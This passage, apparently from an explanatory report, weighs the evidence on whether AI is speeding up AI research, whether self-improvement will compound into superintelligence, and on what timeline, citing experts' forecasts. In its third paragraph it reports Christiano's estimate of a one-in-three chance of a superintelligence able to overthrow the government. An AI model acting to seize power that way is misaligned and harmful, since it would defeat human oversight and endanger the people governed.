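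There is also direct evidence that AI still does badly at open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. Patel (2026) agrees that current systems have serious weaknesses. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says it is "totally wrong" to think that a model such as GPT-6 could already automate all office work. He has argued for a year and a half that the models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive.

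This evidence supports Williams's three claims to very different degrees. AI is speeding up AI research, at least where someone can define the task and check the answer. Whether that acceleration will compound until it produces superintelligence is less clear, and Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no such explosion is imminent. The claim that superintelligence would transform the world almost at once has the least evidence, because no one has yet observed a superintelligence.

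Nevertheless, according to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic now warns investors in its share registration document that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, is more alarmed. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence within a year that could overthrow the government.

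Others who know the field well expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. They disagree about whether AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data. In the scenario they discussed, better AI uses the same chips more efficiently, which produces still better AI, until ten years of progress fit into about six months. Kokotajlo thinks this will more likely than not produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

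Erdil's figure is much lower, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20 per cent chance means governments need a serious plan. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the end of 2027. Erdil expects AI that by then can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.
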